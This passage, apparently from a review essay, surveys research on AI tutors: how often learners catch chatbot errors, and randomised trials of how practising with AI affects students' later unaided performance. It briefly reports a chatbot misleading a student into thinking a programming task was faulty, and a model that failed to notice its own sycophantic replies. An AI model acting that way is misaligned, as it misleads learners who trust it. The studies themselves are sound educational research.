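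According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced learners' confidence in their own ability.

Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Scores fell most among women and people with little prior knowledge of statistics. The causes of these differences are unclear. Beginners and non-native speakers are also the people who might gain most from a patient tutor.

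The design was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups are more likely to have affected the results than under full random assignment. A few participants may have noticed an error without reporting it. On the other hand, ordinary students get no bonus for finding mistakes and often have no textbook open beside the chat, so the 15% figure could well overstate how often they notice errors. The practice scores show that errors hurt learners' work during practice, but not how long the effect lasted.

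*How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) warns that a chatbot may convince a learner that a task is faulty when the chatbot simply can't do it. The study set a programming task designed to make GPT-3.5 fail. One participant tried several times to get a working solution, received misleading replies and ended the session.

### What retrieval, checking and stated uncertainty can fix

With retrieval, software searches a collection of texts, such as a teacher's notes, and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. This should help when the model lacks a fact or the course's notation. It could also help check a student's claim that her notes support her, if the notes are in the collection and the tutor searches for them. But the model still has to interpret the student's working. When Lee and colleagues let models search a list of misconceptions for similar ones before choosing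 one, Mistral's accuracy rose from 7.7% to 25.5%, while Qwen3.5's fell slightly, from 54.5% to 51.8%. Because the models didn't search course materials, this is only indirect evidence about retrieval from a teacher's notes. Retrieval can also cause errors, as when Pisan's tutor made up citations after its search found nothing.

Checking can happen before or after the tutor replies. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) argues that tutors often mislead students because they mistake a wrong solution for a right one. It proposes verifying the student's solution as a separate task before writing the reply. An answer key makes verification easier and probably explains much of LearnLM's low error rate.

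Having a language model check a tutor's finished reply can make the feedback worse if the tutor is already accurate. In *When Verification Hurts*, Yasir, Tithi and colleagues (2026) had each of seven models give feedback on logic proofs as a tutor, then review that feedback as a judge that had the full solution. The review improved results when the original feedback was less than 70% accurate. When the feedback was already more than 85% accurate, the review lowered results by 4 to 6 percentage points because the judge made good feedback too specific.

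*LeanTutor* (2025) uses a language model for the conversation and a theorem prover for the reasoning, so one model doesn't have to rely on another. The theorem prover is software that checks each step of a proof mechanically. It won't accept an invalid step, but the student's sentences still have to be translated correctly into its formal language.

When a tutor still makes errors, it can help students by stating how uncertain its answers are. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, sets a sensible rule that feedback should not sound authoritative when the system has no reason to be sure. A system can follow this rule only if it can detect when its answers are uncertain. GPT-5.2 failed to identify its own sycophantic replies, which suggests that a model's assessment of its own work can be unreliable.

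A simpler option is to have the tutor express doubt in every reply. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Students who see the same warning on every reply may also discount correct replies. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors but did not lead them to consult other sources more often.

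### Why beginners miss errors, and whether fewer errors make them careless

Many of the learners in the statistics study checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew. That is reasonable for an expert, but a beginner has little knowledge to check a reply against, and what she does believe may be the misconception that brought her to the tutor. Some participants assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, because its replies were fluent and confident and the topic was new to them. Tiffany Li, who led the study, told Stevens News that teachers might wait to introduce chatbots until students have learned the basics.

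A common worry is that tutors will do more harm as they improve, because students who rarely see mistakes will stop looking for them. Some evidence fits this. The statistics learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often, although the researchers did not assign trust at random.

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly. It randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback on maths problems or feedback that was wrong 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. Learners whose feedback was always correct improved more than those who received none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those given only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems, which suggests that they noticed the errors and worked things out for themselves. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed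 no significant gain, perhaps because the feedback was right often enough that learners trusted it even when it was wrong.

So learners can become more alert when errors are constant. But even the 50% group saw hundreds of times more errors than LearnLM's supervisors found, and the experiment cannot show whether students become less careful as a tutor's error rate falls from, say, 5% to 1%. The tests before and after also used identical questions, which makes them a weak measure of learning.

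Even if vigilance does fall, beginners lose little because they catch few errors to begin with. If a tutor is wrong in 10% of its replies and students catch 15% of the errors, 8.5% of replies contain an error they miss. If a better tutor is wrong in 5% of its replies and students stop checking altogether, 5% of replies contain an error they miss. For these students, any cut in errors of more than 15% outweighs a complete loss of vigilance, unless each missed error does more harm because they trust the tutor more.

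The worry is stronger for people who are good at checking. If a tutor gets 10% of its replies wrong and a teacher catches 80% of those errors, she lets through mistakes in 2% of replies. If the tutor's error rate falls to 5% but she stops reading closely, she lets through up to 5%. A school that relies on staff to supervise its tutor could therefore pass on more mistakes after an upgrade, unless it keeps testing whether staff still catch them.

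## Experiments that take the tutor away

A tutor that makes no mistakes may still leave a student less able to work alone. To measure this, researchers let some students practise with AI and others without it, then give everyone the same test without AI. If they assign the groups at random, a difference in scores too large to be chance must come from how the students practised.

Suppose sixty students have just had a lesson on expanding brackets. Thirty practise with an AI tutor and thirty with a textbook. After half an hour, the teacher collects the laptops and books and hands out a test that includes 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4. If the tutor group scores lower, it learned less from the practice than the textbook group did.

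The comparison works only if the group without AI does not use it. In pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment with programmers, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then recruited from a different platform and checked screen recordings.

Most of these experiments randomise only access to AI and let students decide how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts such experiments in a separate tier for this reason. If students who ask for hints outscore those who ask for answers, the hints may have helped, or the students who wanted hints may already have been more diligent.

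### A maths trial in a Turkish high school

The best-known experiment of this kind took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper that the journal PNAS published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students took part, in about 50 classes across grades 9 to 11.

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's maths. Each session began with a lecture and worked examples from the teacher. Students then practised, and afterwards took an exam on the same concepts without laptops, books or notes. Marks from both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, and independent graders used a standard rubric.

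The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. The control group had textbooks and class notes. The second group had GPT Base, an open chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and was instructed only to act as a maths tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, a guided tutor with the same interface. Teachers wrote its hidden prompt, which included the correct solutions and instructions to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

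| Help during practice | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the control group's average. If that average had been 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the open chatbot group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. The guided tutor group would have scored about 68 in practice and 30 in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools successful.

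In the chat logs, most students asked the open chatbot for the answer and copied what it gave them, although it was right only 51% of the time. This may explain why it did harm. The abstract of the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes students as using GPT-4 as a "crutch". Students with the guided tutor more often tried the problems themselves and asked for help along the way.

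But unlike the open chatbot, the guided tutor gave hints and had the right answers, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the hints from the benefit of accuracy. Some of the open chatbot's harm may have come from students copying its wrong methods and then using them in the exam.

Students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the open chatbot thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better than the control group. Soderstrom and Bjork's findings would predict both mistakes.

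A better tutor than the guided one might have raised exam scores. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering". The study also covered only one subject at one school, when chatbots were still a novelty, and students took the exam minutes after the practice.

### Two trials in which students learned more

That same autumn, the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran a trial at Harvard with a much better result for AI. It involved 194 students in an introductory physics course for life-science majors. Half learned a topic in class while the other half learned it in their dormitories with an AI tutor, and the following week they swapped. Because every student in a crossover trial like this learns both ways, any difference is unlikely to be due to one group being stronger.

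The tutor, PS2 Pal, ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models. According to The Hechinger Report, its instructions were to keep replies to a few sentences, give only one step at a time and encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. It had all the correct solutions and the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. Staff supervised the sessions over Zoom.

Students took short tests before and after each lesson. In preliminary figures from Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), they averaged 4.4 after lessons with the tutor and 3.6 after lessons in class, and the gain with the tutor was about twice as large. These figures imply a starting score of about 2.8 and gains of 1.6 and 0.8. Students also took less time with the tutor and felt more engaged and motivated.

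The comparison was demanding because students in the class worked on problems together and got feedback from an experienced lecturer, which should teach more than a textbook and notes. However, the trial compared two complete lessons, so it does not isolate the effect of the language model. Students with the tutor could work at their own pace, and Kestin and Miller credit both this and the personal feedback for the gain. A well-made set of interactive exercises without a language model might have produced part of it. The final test came straight after the lesson, so the trial does not show how much the students remembered later.

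Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain even with an open chatbot. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About half the students could use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on their computers. The others could read, search the web and use the college library's site, but could not use AI.

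Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, again without help. Nobody had warned them about these later tests, and almost none of them had looked anything up in between.

On the first test, the control group averaged 56.3%, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD). A week later, the control group averaged 50.0%, and the advantage was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The second essays by students with access were 0.24 SD better than the control group's. Both later results narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level, so a lasting gain is likely but not certain. About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

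The immediate gain may be partly due to rule-breaking, which was more common in the AI group during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted to it, the effect fell to 0.15 SD. They found no rule-breaking a week later.

They also read the chat logs to see what students had used AI for. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it as a tutor, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. The table compares each group with the control group, in SD:

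| Use of AI | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage had gone a week later. There were only about six of them, 9% of the users, and they chose to use AI in this way. The results for students who had AI do some of the work and also used it as a tutor are more informative. A detector classified more than half of their text as AI-generated, yet they seem to have kept about as much of their gain as those who used AI only as a tutor. Having AI write some of the essay may do little harm if the student also asks it to explain the subject.

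After the second test, students in the AI group guessed, on average, that access to AI had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the estimated 3.9. The control group thought access would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

### When the answers are correct

The Turkish trial did not settle whether a chatbot that gave correct answers would still do harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with GPT-5 that suggest it can. The researchers recruited 1,222 American adults online for sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. Two experiments used fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college admissions test.

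People in the AI group had an assistant beside the problems, preloaded with each problem and its solution. They could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant disappeared without warning for the last three problems. The control group worked on the same problems unaided throughout. In the fraction experiments, both groups saw the correct solution after any wrong answer, so the control group could also learn from its mistakes.

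Liu and colleagues also wanted to know whether people would give up more easily. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treated pressing the "skip" button as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The results on the final three problems were:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group and control | Skipped, AI group and control | Effect on problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | −0.45 SD |
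| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | −0.20 SD |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | −0.42 SD |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but anyone with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

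For the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone a short pretest without AI and used it to decide whom to exclude. The effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. There is still good evidence that the AI group solved fewer problems afterwards. The evidence that it became less persistent is weaker, because it comes from the flawed first experiment and the small third one.

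In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Those who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. They had practised in much the same way as the control group, so they were probably more able or more determined in ways the pretest didn't detect. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints, so their higher score doesn't show that hints protected them.

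The participants also had little reason to learn, since they earned a flat fee and did not need the fractions for anything. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours, and they did not test a guided tutor.

Shen and Tamkin tested people for whom the skill was more relevant. Their main study, done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional software developers. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Everyone received written instructions and examples, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code.

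The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower on a 27-point quiz taken straight afterwards. They hadn't saved a significant amount of time, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The control group had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which was frustrating but good practice.

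Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
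| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and nobody was assigned to a pattern, but the last row suggests that a school that measures engagement by counting messages could overrate students who are learning little. Those four people asked a lot of questions and took the longest, yet scored the lowest.

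*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) extends the delay to two days. In the study, 29 participants worked on programming tasks with AI and 26 without. The group without AI scored higher on a retention quiz, both immediately afterwards and 48 hours later. On the later quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had handed in, compared with 4% of the other group. The group without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on the third task (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so part of its advantage may come from extra study time.

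### Two years of ordinary use

None of these experiments involved more than a few hours of practice. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China, using 30 months of records up to June 2025. The students chose their own tools, mostly Chinese ones such as Doubao and DeepSeek. Their monthly closed-book exams served as unaided tests.

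Strömberg and colleagues used difference-in-differences rather than a randomised experiment. This method compares the change in students' scores after they start using AI with the change over the same period among students who never use it. For example, if new users' scores fall from 100 to 80 while non-users' scores stay at 100, the estimated effect is −20.

Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for senior high school and college, which cover several years of work, fell more slowly. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, scores were 24% lower on the senior high school exam and 18% lower on the college exam. The average drop across all users was about 7%.

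Strömberg and colleagues put the fall in monthly scores at 1.4 SD, which would be a very large effect for any educational change. The figure is this high partly because they averaged each student's marks across seven to nine subjects, and such averages vary much less between students than marks in one subject do. Measured against the spread in a single subject, the effect would be about half as large, but still larger than most of the randomised results.

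About four-fifths of the AI users seemed to be handing their homework over to the AI. They finished faster than even the quickest non-users and got good homework marks, but then did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users also scored about the same in exams.

Strömberg and colleagues have fairly strong evidence against the possibility that students turned to AI because they were losing interest in school and would have done worse anyway. The two groups had almost identical scores before the AI users started, and only five non-users in the entire sample saw their scores fall by more than 20% within six months. If such falls had another common cause, they should have appeared among non-users in 2022 and 2023, when few students used AI. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because students reported their own starting dates in June 2025,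 sometimes years later, and the entrance-exam estimates rest on only one or two sets of results per student.

The loss may also be shrinking. Measured after five months of AI use, it fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, which suggests that students or teachers were adapting.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the main results side by side. None of these studies used a model newer than GPT-5.

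| Study | AI and date | Time with AI | Comparison group | Unaided test | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, open chatbot | GPT-4, 2023 | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | Same session | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | GPT-4, 2023 | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | Textbook and notes | Same session | No clear difference |
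| Harvard physics trial | Guided tutor on a GPT model, 2023 | One lesson | Active-learning class | End of lesson | Gain about twice as large |
| Contractor and Reyes | GPT-4o, 2025 | Up to 35 minutes | Web and library | At once; one week later | +0.28 SD; +0.21 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o, reported January 2026 | Up to 35 minutes | Same tasks without AI | At once | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5, reported 2026 | 10–15 minutes | Same problems without AI | At once | −0.20 to −0.45 SD |
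| Strömberg and colleagues | Mostly Chinese chatbots, 2022–2025 | Months to years | Students who never used AI | Monthly exams | 20% lower after six months |

The negative results are not typical of these experiments, though they have had more attention. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised experiments that ended in an unaided test and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% CI 0.08 to 0.29). Many experiments in the field use tutors built for teaching, so this average is weak evidence about the open chatbots that most students use.

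The results differ partly because the control groups were doing different things. In Turkey, a teacher had just explained the topic, and the students still needed practice. The control group practiced, while the students with the open chatbot mostly copied. At Middlebury, nobody had explained carbon capture to the students, so a chatbot that could answer questions gave them help that the control group lacked. Kestin recommends his own tutor mainly for introducing new material before class. An AI tutor may therefore help most when a student needs an explanation and do most harm when it replaces practice.

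The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study fit this pattern less well, because Trio was new to them and they still learned less with AI. But they were told to finish as fast as possible. At Middlebury, the researchers told students their main task was to learn, and correct test answers earned them tickets in a prize draw. The Turkish students got marks for their practice answers, which gave them a reason to copy. The same chatbot is likely to do more harm when students get credit for finishing than when they expect a test.

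Whether the tutor gives the answer also matters. In the Turkish trial, students with the guided tutor did 0.18 SD better in the exam than those with the open chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered students towards different uses of the same AI. In four of them, steering students towards learning raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. In another, students with a guided tutor did no better on tests of knowledge than those with ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. Withholding answers therefore seems to help more often than not, though these comparisons do not show when a tutor should eventually give one.

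How students use the time they save is another reason for caution about the Middlebury gain. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but the AI group spent less of it writing and used some of the time saved to read and search. The Chinese students saved 19 minutes per assignment and appear to have spent little of that time on learning. Contractor and Reyes say their result does not imply that AI will raise learning overall, because students outside a laboratory can stop when the essay is done.

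Finally, most of the tests came within minutes, too soon to show what students would retain. A drop in performance may also be temporary, because a student whose assistant has just been taken away may do badly out of annoyance and be fine the next day. The Middlebury advantage fell by nearly half in a week, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The Chinese losses grew for six months, then levelled off. Randomised trials lasting a term or more are needed to tell which pattern is usual.

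Better models alone will not remove the problem. GPT-4 gave the Turkish students a wrong answer about half the time, but the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments was always right, and people who relied on it still did worse when working alone. Greater accuracy also makes copying more effective during practice, so students may be more tempted to copy.

### The wider evidence

Reviewers at Stanford have twice counted the studies that can show cause and effect in this area. The first review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, March 2026), covered kindergarten through high school. According to Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, the search found more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies. Most of those measured short-term task performance instead of lasting knowledge, and none tested a tool for students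 in a US school.

*AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a finding from the OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* that students often produce better work with AI, but the gains frequently disappear when the students lose access, and sometimes turn into losses. The Turkish trial fits this pattern, and the Middlebury experiment is an exception.

In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review and limited it to generative AI, including general chatbots, AI tutors and automated feedback. The number of causal papers had risen to 52, with faster growth in studies of tools for students than in studies of tools for teachers. Stanford SCALE counts quasi-experiments as well as randomised trials, so not all 52 are experiments like the Turkish one. Five of the new studies tested student tools in US schools. The reviewers think the findings on what AI does for American pupils can guide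 school leaders but do not yet apply broadly across the country's schools.

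## Experiments on who decides when help is given

Tutoring software can choose when to offer help, or it can wait for the student to ask. Experiments that compare the two are directly relevant to learner autonomy because they vary how much control students have and then test what they can do alone.

### Chess practice with a help button

Stefanos Poulidis, with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had both worked on the Turkish trial, recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of practice at home. The players had trained for at least a year and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's March 2026 blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. They got $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses. The tutor gave tips beside a chessboard and did not hold conversations. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that chatbots change too quickly for a study of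 long-term effects, whereas chess stays the same.

According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's overview of its platform, everyone played against a chess engine set to their level. When the software found an important position, it told players that there was a best move without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the move and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move and the idea behind it whenever they clicked it.

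After 12 weeks, players with the button had improved by 30% when playing without help, compared with 64% for players who didn't have the button. The gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks later.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that the players with the button asked for about five moves a game in the first week and 11 by the last, when they were asking every three or four moves. They did better in practice games at first, but the other group eventually caught up. The players with the button also played 24% fewer practice games, and many said that clicking it made them feel they had achieved less.

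Players in the button group knew that using the tips was hurting their learning. "Using the option won’t win me games against humans later on," one said. When the researchers asked which kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the group picked training without tips, more than picked any other option. Hamsa Bastani compares the button to a jar of cookies in the kitchen cabinet.

Strong players over-relied on the button, just as beginners did. The button reduced learning less for more motivated players, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even they learned less with it than without it.

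The harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking in very easy or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. This finding is less secure than the overall gap between the groups because players chose when to ask for help, but it is what one would expect if players learn through the effort of finding a move.

The trial changed two things at once, though. Players with the button controlled when they got help, and they could also get a different kind of help, the answer, before trying to find it themselves. A third group that could request alerts but not moves would have shown whether control itself does any harm. The result may be due more to easy access to solutions than to choice.

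The more successful group in the trial saw the best move every time they missed one at an important moment, but only after committing to a move of their own. The trial therefore also does not support a tutor that never gives answers. With the bracket problem, a tutor using the more successful group's method would tell the student that her second line needs another look, wait for her correction, and then confirm it or show her the right line.

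Both groups also improved more than club members who had not joined the study. Those members may have been less motivated, so the comparison probably overstates the platform's benefit, but it suggests that practice with too much help was better than no extra practice.

### A textbook and a tutor in Berlin

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected students to learn more if they had to read by themselves before using a tutor. They recorded this prediction in advance but found the opposite.

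In February 2025, 334 university students came to a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. They read an excerpt from an economics textbook and took a test to measure their starting level. They then had 25 minutes to study a second, seven-page excerpt. One group had only the text, another also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes. Nobody could take notes, open other websites or finish early. Everyone then answered 25 multiple-choice questions without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 per correct answer.

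Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average. Students who had it throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

The two tutor groups differed by 0.21 SD (p = 0.066). If the delay had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. The paper's abstract calls the difference significant, but the p-value is above the usual 5% threshold. The result is good evidence against the prediction that waiting helps and weaker evidence that waiting does harm.

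Fischer and colleagues attribute the result to how the students used the tutor. Students with full access still read the textbook, for 5.7 minutes on average before their first message, and then used the tutor more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent many messages as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think these students had been saving up questions and that this interrupted their learning, while students with full access could clear up confusion when it arose and go back to reading.

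The students who waited had the tutor for 15 minutes instead of 25, so they may have learned less because they had less help. This explanation fits the scores equally well. An experiment could separate timing from quantity by giving both groups 15 minutes and letting only one group choose when to use the tutor.

The kind of test may also have mattered. Students with full access used more of their messages for summaries and other memory aids, and fewer for questions about concepts, although neither difference was quite significant. Memory aids are useful for a multiple-choice test a few minutes later but might help less after a month.

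### What could reconcile the two results

| | Chess clubs | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 216 players, about half 18 or younger | 334 university students |
| Time with the tutor | 12 weeks | Up to 25 minutes |
| Group with more control | Could reveal the best move at any time | Could question the tutor from the start |
| Group with less control | Alerts, then feedback after each important move | Same tutor after ten minutes |
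| Payment | $10, plus up to $150 in bonuses | €0.25 per correct answer; €16.72 on average |
| Unaided test | After 12 weeks and again some weeks later | At once |
| Result of more control | Gain of 30% instead of 64% | 0.21 SD higher |

The most important difference is probably the task. The chess players were practising how to find the best move, and the button found it for them. The Berlin tutor could explain a page of economics, but it could not answer test questions the students had not yet seen, so they still had to understand and remember the material.

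The length of a study also matters. The chess players' reliance grew over three months, so the button might have seemed harmless if the trial had ended after one evening. A 25-minute session is too short for a habit to form.

Both studies paid participants, but the immediate rewards differed. Each click gave a chess player a better position in a game she wanted to win, and the platform had a leaderboard. In Berlin, messaging the tutor earned nothing by itself, and participants had little to do in the cubicle but study.

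Age explains less than it first seems to, since about half the chess players were adults and greater skill did not protect them. Self-control may matter more. In Berlin, the tutor raised scores by 0.50 SD among students less concerned about being bored and by almost nothing among the rest. It also helped procrastinators less than other students. The groups compared were small, and Fischer and colleagues treat these results only as suggestive.

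A review of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, supports the same conclusion. The average effect of generative AI was 0.86 SD for students who were good at regulating their learning and 0.28 SD for those who were not. Letting students decide when to get help could therefore widen the gap between the two groups, even if both gain.

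How much help students use matters, as does whether they can get it. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let people request AI help during logic problems. Heavy users developed weaker skills than comparable participants, while light users did about as well as similar people who used no AI. Participants chose how much help to request, so something else about the heavy users may explain part of the difference.

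### Advice instead of limits

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested a third approach, which was to leave access to an AI assistant open and teach students how to use it. He built the assistant in ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a Chilean university, using lecture notes, problem sets and past exams from ten semesters, and any student on the course could use it.

He first tried to get more students to use the assistant. Before the midterm in September 2025, a randomly chosen third of them received three messages with a link, an example question and a short video. The share who had used the assistant rose from 51% to about 62%, but midterm grades changed by only 0.05 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero.

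Before the final exam, he randomly chose about half the students for a different set of emails. These contained prompts to paste into the assistant:

- The first asked it to act as a tutor, hold back the final answer, guide the student step by step and finish with a similar exercise for her to do alone.
- The second asked for practice questions without solutions, then corrections and a new variation.
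- The third asked it to solve an exercise, then list likely mistakes and say which part of its own answer might be wrong.

Students who received these emails scored 0.22 SD higher on the final exam (the abstract gives 0.21), and the pass rate rose from 65% to about 77%. Among business students, whose exam had two parts, the gain came entirely from questions that required written reasoning, while multiple-choice scores hardly changed.

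About 35% of the students who were not meant to get the advice saw it anyway, often because classmates passed it on. The effect on those who read it could therefore be larger, and Gallegos estimates it at 0.39 SD.

The two results are not far enough apart to prove that encouragement fails and guidance works. The midterm estimate is imprecise and compatible with a gain of 0.2 SD. The stakes also differed, because students had to pass the course to continue to the master's stage of their degree.

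The emails may also have helped by prompting students to revise particular topics without opening the assistant. They came from the course coordinators in the last two days before the exam and named topics to practise, including probit and logit models and the Gauss–Markov assumptions, which a student could have taken as a hint about the exam. Gallegos says the emails added no course content, but accepts that they may have changed how students studied more generally.

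One of the experiments in Contractor and Reyes's review showed that advice does not always raise exam scores. The Chilean emails were more usable than a warning because they included text that students could paste once to set up a tutor that would hold back answers. Knowing that the button was bad for them did not help the chess players.

### Coaching students to manage their own learning

Gallegos used emails to teach students how to use the assistant, but the software could do some of this teaching itself. *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support* (Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a randomised trial with school students. The AI support gave them individual feedback in real time on their thinking, their motivation and how they monitored their own learning, which are the processes in Zimmerman's cycle of self-regulated learning.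 For the student with the bracket problem, such feedback might be a question, before her next attempt, about how she plans to check it.

Fütterer also led a policy paper on AI and self-regulated learning in schools. According to the summary in LEAD Graduate School & Research Network's *AI in schools* (2026), AI can serve pupils as a service provider that does the task, a teaching assistant that helps with the subject, or a learning coach that helps them plan and reflect. The paper favours the coach and warns of "skill-skipping", where pupils never learn a basic skill because AI has always done it for them.

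Pupils can become dependent on the coaching itself. A pupil who checks her work only when the software reminds her has not learned to regulate her own learning. To find out whether coaching worked, a researcher would have to remove it and see whether she still plans and checks her work.

### An attempt first, then help

A tutor can also make the student try before it helps. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tested this in September 2023 with 97 students on an online graduate course in data science. Each student compared a correct program with a faulty one and wrote a hint for the faulty program's author. Some worked alone, some could see a hint from GPT-4 at any time, and some had to write their own hint first, then revise it after seeing GPT-4's.

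| | Worked alone | Help on demand | Help after an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that found none of the mistakes | about 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median time in the first week | 11 min | 12 min | 28 min |
| Average score on the final test, out of 10 | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

Students who tried first and then got help wrote the best hints. They clearly did better than students who worked alone, but they were not significantly better than the on-demand group at finding mistakes. They also wrote their final versions while they could see GPT-4's hint, so hint quality measures their performance with help.

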